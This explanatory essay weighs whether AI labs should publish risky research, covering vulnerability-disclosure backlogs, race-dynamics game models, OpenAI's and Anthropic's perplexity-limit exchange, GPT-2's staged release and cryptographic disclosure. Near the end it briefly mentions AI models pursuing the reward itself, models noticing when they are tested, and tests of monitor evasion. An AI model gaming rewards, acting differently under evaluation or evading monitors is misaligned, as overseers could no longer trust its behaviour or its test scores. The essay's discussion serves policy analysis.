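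### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

A single flaw can still be fixed quickly. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives selected organizations access to Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses the models to scan open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. After a month, serious flaws were taking about two weeks on average to patch, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. But some of the people who maintain open-source programs had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

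By November, a long queue of flaws was waiting to be fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found, and conceals the details until defenders have had time to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count of the entries by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger contained 5,276 flaws. Maintainers had fixed 217, or about 4% of those Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 that did not yet appear as fixed, and had yet to report the remaining 193.

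The figure on Anthropic's dashboard (2026) is higher, at 629 flaws patched by maintainers out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) described a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202. Even if Anthropic's number is right, about seven out of eight reported flaws had no known fix.

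The backlog probably looks more dangerous than it is. Many reports were recent. Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the ledger since Garrity's September count, and the ledger showed only 15 more fixes in that time. Others were duplicates, and Anthropic lowered its totals in November after finding many of them (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without an independent check, and warns that some may be false alarms.

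Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had examined 34 by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as minor ones. In Garrity's September analysis, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that serious. False and exaggerated reports don't expose anyone to attack, but they take up the time of the people who have to fix real flaws.

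Large companies that repair their own products have done much better. Google fixed 433 flaws in one update to its Chrome browser in July, 401 of them found by its own staff, compared with 11 in a similar update a year earlier, according to Business Standard. Anthropic reports that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. In data from the security company Synack, the average time to fix a flaw fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Synack sells security testing, so its customers may be more careful than most organizations.

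A finished patch also has to reach users. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a severe flaw that a researcher at Anthropic had reported in Linux, the operating system on many of the internet's servers. Developers fixed the central version in mid-October, but on October 31 two of the main suppliers, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable. By then a security researcher had noticed strangers scanning the internet for what looked like this flaw.

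Some flaws will never get a patch. According to Clubic, VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a device that supermarkets use to control their refrigerators, and recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoys 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in a US government database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the device in March. This resembles the invented case of the 200-week repair, except that a shop owner who hears about the problem can disconnect the device from the internet and plan to replace it.

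The speed of defense varied widely in 2026. Companies with large security teams and automatic updates could often publish soon without leaving their users exposed for long. Volunteer projects were much slower, mainly because people have to check each report, write a repair and test it. In the invented example, a private warning leaves no exposure because defenders need only ten weeks to finish their fix. If a backlog delays the fix until week 70, the same warning leaves 30 weeks of exposure.

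Attackers may no longer take 40 weeks, either. OpenAI reported that one of its unreleased models had produced 948 working attacks on a common version of Linux in October, for roughly $1,279 each, according to Hackaday. Each attack would let someone who already had limited access to a computer take full control of it. During that ten-day run, other people patched more than 100 flaws of the same general kind. Garrity likewise found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If friendly researchers keep finding the same flaws, hostile ones probably do too, so it is risky to rely on a flaw staying secret.

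The curl project has responded by asking people, since October 26, to report minor and moderate flaws in public, and it handles only serious ones in private, according to KIberblick. More than 90% of the reports in recent years concerned minor or moderate flaws. Stenberg hopes that public reporting will lead more people to help assess and fix them. Attackers can see the reports too, but they gain little from a minor flaw.

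### Biology and slower defenses

For some biological threats, the invented 200-week case may be more realistic than the ten-week one. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that there is still no vaccine for HIV. A paper that helps somebody produce a dangerous virus gives defenders little in return if they can't make a vaccine or treatment, though publication may be worth the risk if they can make one in a reasonable time.

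Defending against a disease takes much longer than patching software, even when the work goes quickly. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed in record time, but regulators authorized them about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and distributing them took much longer. The episode also supports openness, because vaccine developers started work as soon as the genome was available. The virus was already spreading, so keeping the genome secret would have delayed the vaccines without preventing the outbreak.

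Publication is less risky if attackers can't use what they read, but AI might help them by explaining research they could not otherwise follow. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested how much AI helped beginners in a real laboratory. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks representing steps in a virology procedure, and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

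The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial rules out a very large benefit for beginners using mid-2025 models, but not a moderate one. It suggests that written instructions were not enough and that a lack of practical skill held people back.

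This is only modest reassurance about publication. Today's models are much stronger than those in the trial. Trained biologists also already have the practical skill, so they may gain more from a new paper than beginners do, and they are closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

Biologists have sometimes published a dangerous finding without its most sensitive details. In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. Federal researchers later found that an existing antitoxin neutralized it, and the sequence became public.

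The decision followed much the same logic as the framework, since the scientists warned doctors about the toxin but withheld the information that would have been most dangerous while no treatment existed. But restricting the sequence also made the claim harder for other laboratories to check. The toxin turned out to be a hybrid of known types, so the danger was smaller than it first appeared.

### Defenders who were never told

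Secrecy can also hurt defenders, who won't prepare for a weakness they haven't heard of. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works may make an attacker's job harder, but warn that relying on secrecy gives people a false sense of security.

A private warning helps only the people who receive it. In the Linux case, Hackaday told administrators how to switch off the affected feature while they waited for a patch, and Red Hat and another supplier, AlmaLinux, published rules for blocking the suspicious traffic. If only the core Linux developers had known about the flaw, the people running vulnerable servers could not have taken either step. The supermarket owners needed a public warning even more, because their refrigerator controllers could not be patched.

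This argument is strongest when there are too many defenders to contact individually. Anyone with a telephone could receive a call that uses a cloned voice, and no lab could warn them all in confidence. But most of them need to know only that such calls exist and how to check who is speaking, and don't need the software that makes the voice. Shevlane and Dafoe add that a warning achieves little if the misuse is already obvious to everyone, and that letting "the users decide for themselves" does little to help users who have no good options.

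Few people in computer security favor publishing everything immediately. Hall and colleagues report that the field generally expects researchers who describe an attack to also offer a way to reduce the harm, and that it usually prefers disclosure in stages. The December 2026 joint statement on cryptography was a compromise of this kind.

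## Does sharing knowledge make the race between developers more dangerous?

A paper that no attacker could use can still do harm if it narrows the gap between rival developers and makes each of them less willing to slow down. This was Bostrom's central worry about openness in 2017. He reasoned that if all developers have the same algorithms and source code, only computing power and data separate them. More of them will then be near the front when somebody is about to build the first superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than people.

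### Losing the option to stop

Suppose a team has finished a powerful system and needs six more months to design, build and test the controls that would make it safe. If its nearest rival is a year behind, it can take that time and still be first, but if the rival is two months behind, pausing may only hand the lead to somebody less careful. Bostrom thought the ability to pause would matter most if developers can't invent or install some part of the controls until the rest of the system works, because earlier safety work couldn't replace the pause.

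Safeguards can also reduce performance. In another of Bostrom's examples, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer well ahead of its rivals could accept that for a while and use the time to find a more efficient safeguard or reach an international agreement. Having more rivals also makes it more likely that at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

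The argument applies mainly to methods that labs publish shortly before AI reaches the dangerous stage. Bostrom accepted that a method published long before then would have spread in time even if labs had not published it. Frontier rivals now seem to catch up within months, so by this reasoning most of the harm would come from methods published in perhaps the last year before that stage. Nobody knows when that year will begin or whether it already has.

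ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* roughly estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. Following includes distillation, espionage, copying efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, and reading blog posts about promising techniques, so the estimate can't show how much publication alone contributes.

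The same article gives a reason to think that a leader that slows down may keep some of its lead. If American labs held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. This depends on secrecy, though, because a lab that paused but kept publishing its methods would still be helping its followers.

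Leaders do sometimes slow down. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently delayed training a new model by six weeks, partly because of worries about AI improving itself. Dario Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Six weeks is also short compared with the lag of most followers, so the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required a year.

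### Who would end up in control?

A close race also makes it less likely that a few people will monopolize advanced AI, which Bostrom saw as the main political benefit of openness. Elon Musk gave this benefit as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have "AI superpower".

Bostrom was less sure who would gain. If all developers have the same methods, computing power matters more, and governments and rich companies can buy it. That would favor people who are already powerful, though Bostrom noted that some might prefer them to whichever lab happened to make the crucial discovery. But openness could also help a tiny group, which might supply the one clever idea still missing if everything else were public. Without openness, the group would have to discover everything itself, which a large organization is far more likely to manage.

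He also did not think that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw, so all of them could fail in the same way. It is also harder for many independent powers to agree on restraint, which would be especially dangerous if a future weapon is cheap to make and very hard to defend against. On balance, he judged that a closer race would increase the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

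That judgment depends on how much one fears developers losing control of their systems compared with a takeover by a few people. Someone who distrusts developers but thinks they will probably keep their systems under control could accept all of Bostrom's reasoning about racing and still favor publishing.

### Sharing methods and revealing capabilities

Publishing a training method lets a trailing lab build a better model, which changes who is ahead. Disclosing a model's capabilities, for example by publishing its test scores, affects labs' beliefs about who is ahead without making anyone's model stronger. Those beliefs might lead a rival to speed up, give up, or agree to a joint slowdown.

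METR's assessment of Anthropic in November separated the pace of AI development from the reasons for it quite well. The public learned that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat, but the company redacted the explanation for the speedup.

News of a capability can lead others to acquire it. OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-3, for example, helped convince rivals that such models were worth building. Bostrom expected that openness about capabilities could help society prepare and supervise better, but would make competition worse in some models of the race. He also thought it might make governments more likely to nationalize leading projects, because they could see when and where to step in.

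### A race in which safety costs speed

One of the models Bostrom had in mind was from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and builds on that model.

Several developers compete to build a transformative AI, one powerful enough to change most of society irreversibly. Each makes a single choice, a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. Each also has a capability *c*, meaning how fast it could go without precautions. Chance sets *c* somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Precautions slow a developer down, so

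score = c − s,

and the developer with the highest score wins.

If there is a disaster, everybody gets nothing. Otherwise the winner gets a prize worth 1, so its expected payoff equals its safety, *s*, the probability that it avoids a disaster. A loser's expected payoff is (1 − e) times the winner's safety, where *e* is enmity, or how much a developer minds losing. At e = 0, a developer values a rival's victory as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

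Now suppose that everybody knows all the capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, so winning is worth almost s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays whenever *s* is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which nobody wants to overtake:

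winner's safety = Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and 1 otherwise.

If enmity is 0.8 and the winner's lead is 0.1, the winner's safety is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the chance of disaster is 87.5%. With a lead of 0.6, safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. A leader that is ahead by 0.8 or more can be completely safe. Below that point, halving the lead halves the winner's safety. Bostrom feared that shared methods would reduce safety in this way, by shrinking the lead.

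Adding competitors raises the risk of disaster, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the average risk is 67% with two developers and 83% with five. These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts for real AI.

### Can it be safer not to know?

Armstrong and his co-authors solved the game under three conditions. In one, nobody knows any capability, including their own. In another, each developer knows only its own. In the last, everybody knows everything. They found that more knowledge can raise the overall risk. Solving the two-developer game from the payoffs above gives these average risks of disaster:

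| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but real labs are never in that position because they can test their own models. Publishing capability results moves developers from the fourth column to the fifth. That lowers the risk in the top row, leaves it unchanged in the middle row and raises it in the bottom row.

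The middle row combines two opposite changes. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8. If it knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60% whatever the rival's capability. If both sides then learn that the rival is at 0.7, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If they instead learn that the rival is at 0.1, the leader can raise its safety to 0.7, and the risk falls to 30%.

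Disclosure can make a race less dangerous by showing competitors that they are far apart, or more dangerous by showing them that they are close. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied both effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, an advantage improves a competitor's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win, and a race is "decisive" if a small advantage improves the odds greatly. They found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities adds to the danger only when the race is highly decisive. If a small lead improves the odds only slightly, a developer who learns that a rival is close has less reason to cut back on safety.

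The largest American labs seem to be within months of one another, which is the more dangerous case in the first comparison. It is much less clear whether the race between them is decisive. In ordinary business it is not, since several labs have large revenues at the same time. It might become decisive if AI begins to improve itself quickly and the first lab to reach that point pulls away from the rest.

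Developers could also make losing the race matter less. Bova and his co-authors add to the Armstrong model a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits. The clause would take effect only if all competitors signed, so no company would give up money alone. If every developer pledged half of its windfall to causes that all of them valued as highly as their own profits, effective enmity would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 in the earlier example. The safety of a leader with a lead of 0.1 would then rise from 0.125 to 0.25. The chance of disaster would still be 75%, so sharing the profits helps but doesn't make up for a very small lead.

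*The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a leader that shares some of its technology with a rival in return for the rival's agreement not to race. The precedent is nuclear policy, in which countries that renounce nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power. The shared technology has to be worth more to the rival than its chance of winning, but not so useful that the rival could break the agreement and overtake the leader. The leader also has to make sharing conditional on the agreement, so a lab that has already published its methods can't offer them in exchange for restraint.

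### When rivals can respond to each other

In the Armstrong model, each developer chooses once, but real labs can change course in response to a competitor. Since September 2026, several lab leaders have called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

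Each company continuously chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* somewhere in between. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the safety line. Above the line, a disaster that ends both companies' profits could happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which it becomes likely) does not fall as the leader gets further ahead of safety. Until then, each company earns

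profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β, so both do better when both advance together.

The result depends on how the hazard compares with two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Because the hazard can change over time, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive. Below the lower threshold, the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger, and the companies can't sustain joint restraint. Above the upper threshold, pacing is stable but unrestricted racing is not, because even a company whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while. Between the two, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

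In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. With a hazard equivalent to 0.9, both companies would earn more by pacing together. But if the leader slows down alone against a rival that always races, and starts racing again once the rival catches up, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep a purely profit-seeking company racing.

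Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds, which would be 0.1 and 0.2 at g = 0.9. Pacing becomes easier to sustain because developers give up less growth by holding back. But starting early matters. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, a pause would be long and the danger would continue during it, so the leader may prefer to keep racing.

### What hidden models do to a slowdown

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company can hide a new model for a period *L* before deploying it. A company that secretly breaks a slowdown can race for that long before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*), which it keeps even if the rival starts racing too. A longer period of secrecy increases this lead and so makes cheating more profitable.

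Companies won't pace at a low hazard, however short the delay, but they can pace at a high enough hazard, however long the delay. At hazards in between, they can pace only if the delay is below a limit. With the same α, β and *g*, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard whenever capabilities exceed safety, that limit is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. These units don't correspond to months, but they show that companies can tolerate nearly seven times as much secrecy when the hazard is 50% higher, because each has more to lose from setting off a race.

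This directly supports publishing capabilities before release, which doesn't require publishing methods. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside labs, such as METR, could shorten the delay. But transparency only makes restraint possible. In their model, if each company expects the other to race, both may race regardless of the delay.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowledge could be dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found it helpful. The findings differ mainly because developers can do different things with the knowledge in each game. In Armstrong's, they can use it only to decide how much safety to give up in a single contest. In Fudenberg and Koh's, each developer can promise to hold back as long as the other does, and can use the knowledge to enforce that promise.

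The models also differ on close races. In the Armstrong game, only a lead protects safety, because the winner takes the prize and a slightly less cautious rival can steal it. In the Fudenberg and Koh game, neither company wins outright and both keep earning until a disaster, so tied companies can pace themselves together. A leader may even pause and let its rival catch up. A tie does not by itself prevent companies from stopping, provided both believe in the danger and fear it enough.

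That condition may not hold in practice. Fudenberg and Koh consider two companies, while Bostrom worried about many teams, at least one of them reckless. Fudenberg and Koh's companies also agree on where the safety line is and how fast the hazard rises. Real developers disagree about both, and a company that thinks the danger is small will want to race for the reasons that apply below the lower threshold. Publishing evidence about risk might therefore help as much as publishing capabilities, by bringing developers' beliefs about the danger closer together.

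Neither model includes a lab that decides to publish its training methods. The equations support Bostrom's concern about sharing methods if a lead over rivals protects safety, but support it much less if rivals can see and respond to one another's moves. They can't show which description fits AI companies better.

### The perplexity exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly tested part of this when they released their internal prediction scores. In an essay for OpenAI published on November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Pachocki's proposal and called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model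 intelligence metric*.

Perplexity, the exponential of the log-perplexity that OpenAI reported, is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is effectively choosing between when it predicts the next token. With natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the model behind OpenAI's mathematical results. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2.0, but doesn't know what they will be.

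Under his proposal, developers would stop at an agreed limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, then continue to the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If algorithms drive most progress, as Kaplan holds, a limit on chips alone would leave much of that progress unrestricted.

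Pachocki himself listed several problems with perplexity. Labs use different test texts and training data. The score doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the score has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will represent larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would become less and less strict.

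The score can miss much of a model's progress. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from training after pretraining, and pretraining has improved quickly again only since GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that it used only a small amount of test data.

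Microsoft responded first, reporting 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, about level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible only because OpenAI let Microsoft use its private test set and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Both companies, and everyone else, learned from it how close Microsoft was to one of OpenAI's models. In the Armstrong game, learning that a race is close can make it more dangerous, but according to Fudenberg and Koh, the same knowledge makes a joint slowdown enforceable.

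Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's curve, called the essay a valuable contribution and said he was eager to work on shared measures. Faisal explains that outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their levels, because the companies measure their models on different data and in different units. Anthropic's charts also included three unreleased internal models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, so rivals learned that they were further behind than Anthropic's products suggested, but not how to catch up.

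Kaplan's main objection was that a low prediction score guarantees a certain level of capability, but a high score doesn't rule it out. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical prediction scores, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. The gains came from reinforcement learning, as they did with OpenAI's reasoning models. A limit based only on prediction would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3.

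Kaplan also warned that a limit on prediction scores would change what labs do. According to IT之家, he cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A lab that reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue the reward itself or goals its developers never intended. Kaplan offered some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. On Anthropic's automated tests, where a lower score means less misalignment, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. He cautioned that newer models are also better at noticing when they are being tested, which makes these scores harder to interpret.

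A lab could also obey a limit on trained models and spend the time looking for better training methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) takes this problem from Anthropic's reply. A lab that did this might jump ahead as soon as the limit rose. The limit doesn't slow research unless it also covers how labs use AI to do that research.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures: a capability index that accounts for later training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants external auditors working inside the labs to check the figures, and a waiting period before a lab uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. The auditors would have the same role as Fudenberg and Koh's embedded evaluators.

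The two companies disagree less than some headlines suggested. Pachocki had already said that perplexity misses reasoning and had asked for limits based on "other measurements" as well. Kaplan's objections apply only to a limit based on perplexity alone, and his reply added to the shared data. But a limit that combines several measurements leaves more room for argument about when somebody has crossed it, and rivals need a clear limit to know when to respond.

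The exchange also falls well short of what the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's paper need. Each lab chose when to publish, and Anthropic revealed its August model only in December. Neither committed to publishing the next figure on a particular date, or to stopping at any figure. thezvi notes that Anthropic told investors in its share sale documents that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

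## Can a lab publish the useful part and hold back the dangerous part?

A lab with a risky result usually has options between publishing everything and staying silent. It can wait, release a weaker version first, remove some details, share the result only with people it has checked, or warn those who can fix a problem before it tells anyone else. These options mostly give people time to prepare. They fail when outsiders get the withheld part some other way, or when nobody uses that time.

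The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and universities, has issued six recommendations for publishing AI research responsibly, aimed at researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It expects open publication to be the right choice in most cases, but it suggests asking how somebody could misuse the work, reviewing it internally before release, and clearing low-risk papers quickly so that reviews don't delay them.

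### Delay

A lab can hold a paper until safeguards are ready, announce a release date in advance, or set a date on which it will reconsider. Announcing a release date at least commits the lab to publishing. A lab that waits for safeguards also decides when they are good enough, so the wait may never end. DeepMind's embargo ends after six months, but it seems to give time mainly to DeepMind's own product teams.

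Waiting can also backfire. The Partnership on AI imagines a lab that holds back a system while it works on safeguards, and a competitor that then launches a similar system without any.

Researchers who delay publishing a discovery risk losing credit for it. To protect their claim, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, which is a short string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the hash, but once the paper is released, readers can check that the two match. The text stays secret only if it is hard to guess. On November 29, 2026, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, posted a hash of the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper. Somebody had worked out the title by the next morning, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. A title is short enough to guess, and anyone can test a guess against the hash. A hash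 of the whole paper, or of the title with some random characters added, would have been much safer.

### Staged release and GPT-2

The best-known attempt at staged release is OpenAI's 2019 rollout of GPT-2, a language model that wrote far more coherent text than its predecessors. OpenAI had trained four versions, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion weights. On February 14 it published a paper, some of the code and the smallest version, but withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions. In May it said it would release the larger versions gradually, so that people could study each one and watch for harm before the next. It released the second version that month, the third in August and the largest in November.

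OpenAI said it worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. Shevlane, who interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, found that OpenAI's staff had other reasons too. A senior employee remembered colleagues urging the company not to release the model before the 2018 US midterm elections. The same employee said the decision was partly symbolic. Some staff expected AI to advance quickly and wanted researchers to get used to withholding things before it mattered. They had also noticed a Google blog post in January 2019 that listed generating long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar model, so OpenAI had to speak first if it wanted to influence how people discussed this ability.

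Many researchers disliked the plan, for several reasons:

- **It seemed arbitrary.** AI usually advances in small steps, so it is hard to say which step is the dangerous one. One researcher joked that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score at predicting Wikipedia text by 0.8, "So it's dangerous now."
- **It looked like self-promotion.** A lab that calls its model newly dangerous is also calling it a breakthrough. University researchers already thought that company labs got too much credit.
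- **It shut them out.** Researchers thought they were well placed to study the model's risks, but OpenAI put limiting its spread ahead of giving them access.
- **It seemed futile.** An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two.

The last objection was largely right, since two students at Brown University recreated GPT-2 before OpenAI released the largest version. Shevlane argues that staged release works only if every other group able to build the model also holds back, and that academic AI research is badly organized for this. In 2020, one major conference accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organizations. Universities normally produce more than half of such papers, and they have little power to stop a researcher from publishing.

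OpenAI said in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused. This doesn't show that the delay worked, because the model may never have been very dangerous. The staged release also drew attention to what was new about GPT-2, its writing ability. Governments could also use language models to sort intercepted messages, but earlier models could already do that about as well, so withholding GPT-2 would have changed little.

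Staged release might work better today, when only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But the early stages help researchers predict the large version's risks only if the small version misbehaves in the same ways, and the small version may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous. OpenAI could not have fixed this weakness by coordinating with others.

### Redaction and vetted access

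A lab can publish a paper without the most dangerous details. It might explain an insight but withhold the trained model, or release code that runs on one chip but not the code that spreads the work over hundreds. This protects people as long as readers can't work out the missing details. The Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical case in which a lab misjudges which parts are harmless, and a student rebuilds the system from what it published. AI models that can explain and extend research probably make such rebuilding easier. A company can also remove commercially valuable details and call it caution. Anthropic could not fully answer the suspicion that it had done this when it redacted METR's assessment.

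A lab can give the dangerous part only to people it trusts instead of removing it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first. Anthropic makes two versions of the same model. Mythos will write a working attack on request. Anthropic trained Fable, the public version, to refuse, and a second program screens what users ask it. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that Project Glasswing grew to around 200 organizations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

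This arrangement gives defenders a head start only if attackers have nothing as good. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, said that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws but not uniquely good at it. If he was right, restricting Mythos kept the best tool from many defenders while attackers still had decent alternatives.

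Defenders outside the trusted group also depend on others' decisions. Global Times' *Chinese cybersecurity expert* reports complaints that many Chinese companies have only restricted access to leading foreign models, and that asking about security can trigger identity checks or get an account suspended. Global Times is a state newspaper and the article promotes Chinese models, but the complaint would be reasonable from any country whose software the trusted organizations don't maintain.

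Access can also end suddenly. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that the US Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. A government can't revoke access to a published paper this way, which helps defenders who have read it but is a drawback if the paper is dangerous.

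### Coordinated disclosure in cryptography

Coordinated disclosure works best when the discoverer knows whom to tell. A researcher who finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft, which can fix it. But if a lab learns to make convincing fake video, the weakness is in human eyesight, which nobody can fix. The lab could warn people who build detectors, but it would have to check who they are, and looking for them might reveal the discovery.

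Cryptography falls between these cases. Browser makers, cloud companies and standards bodies can replace a weak algorithm, but it takes years, and almost everyone who uses the internet depends on the result. In 2026 Anthropic handled each of three sets of cryptographic findings differently, largely because of how many people relied on the algorithms and how practical the attacks were.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. Publication did little harm because HAWK was still a candidate to become a US standard and no working system was at risk. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication.

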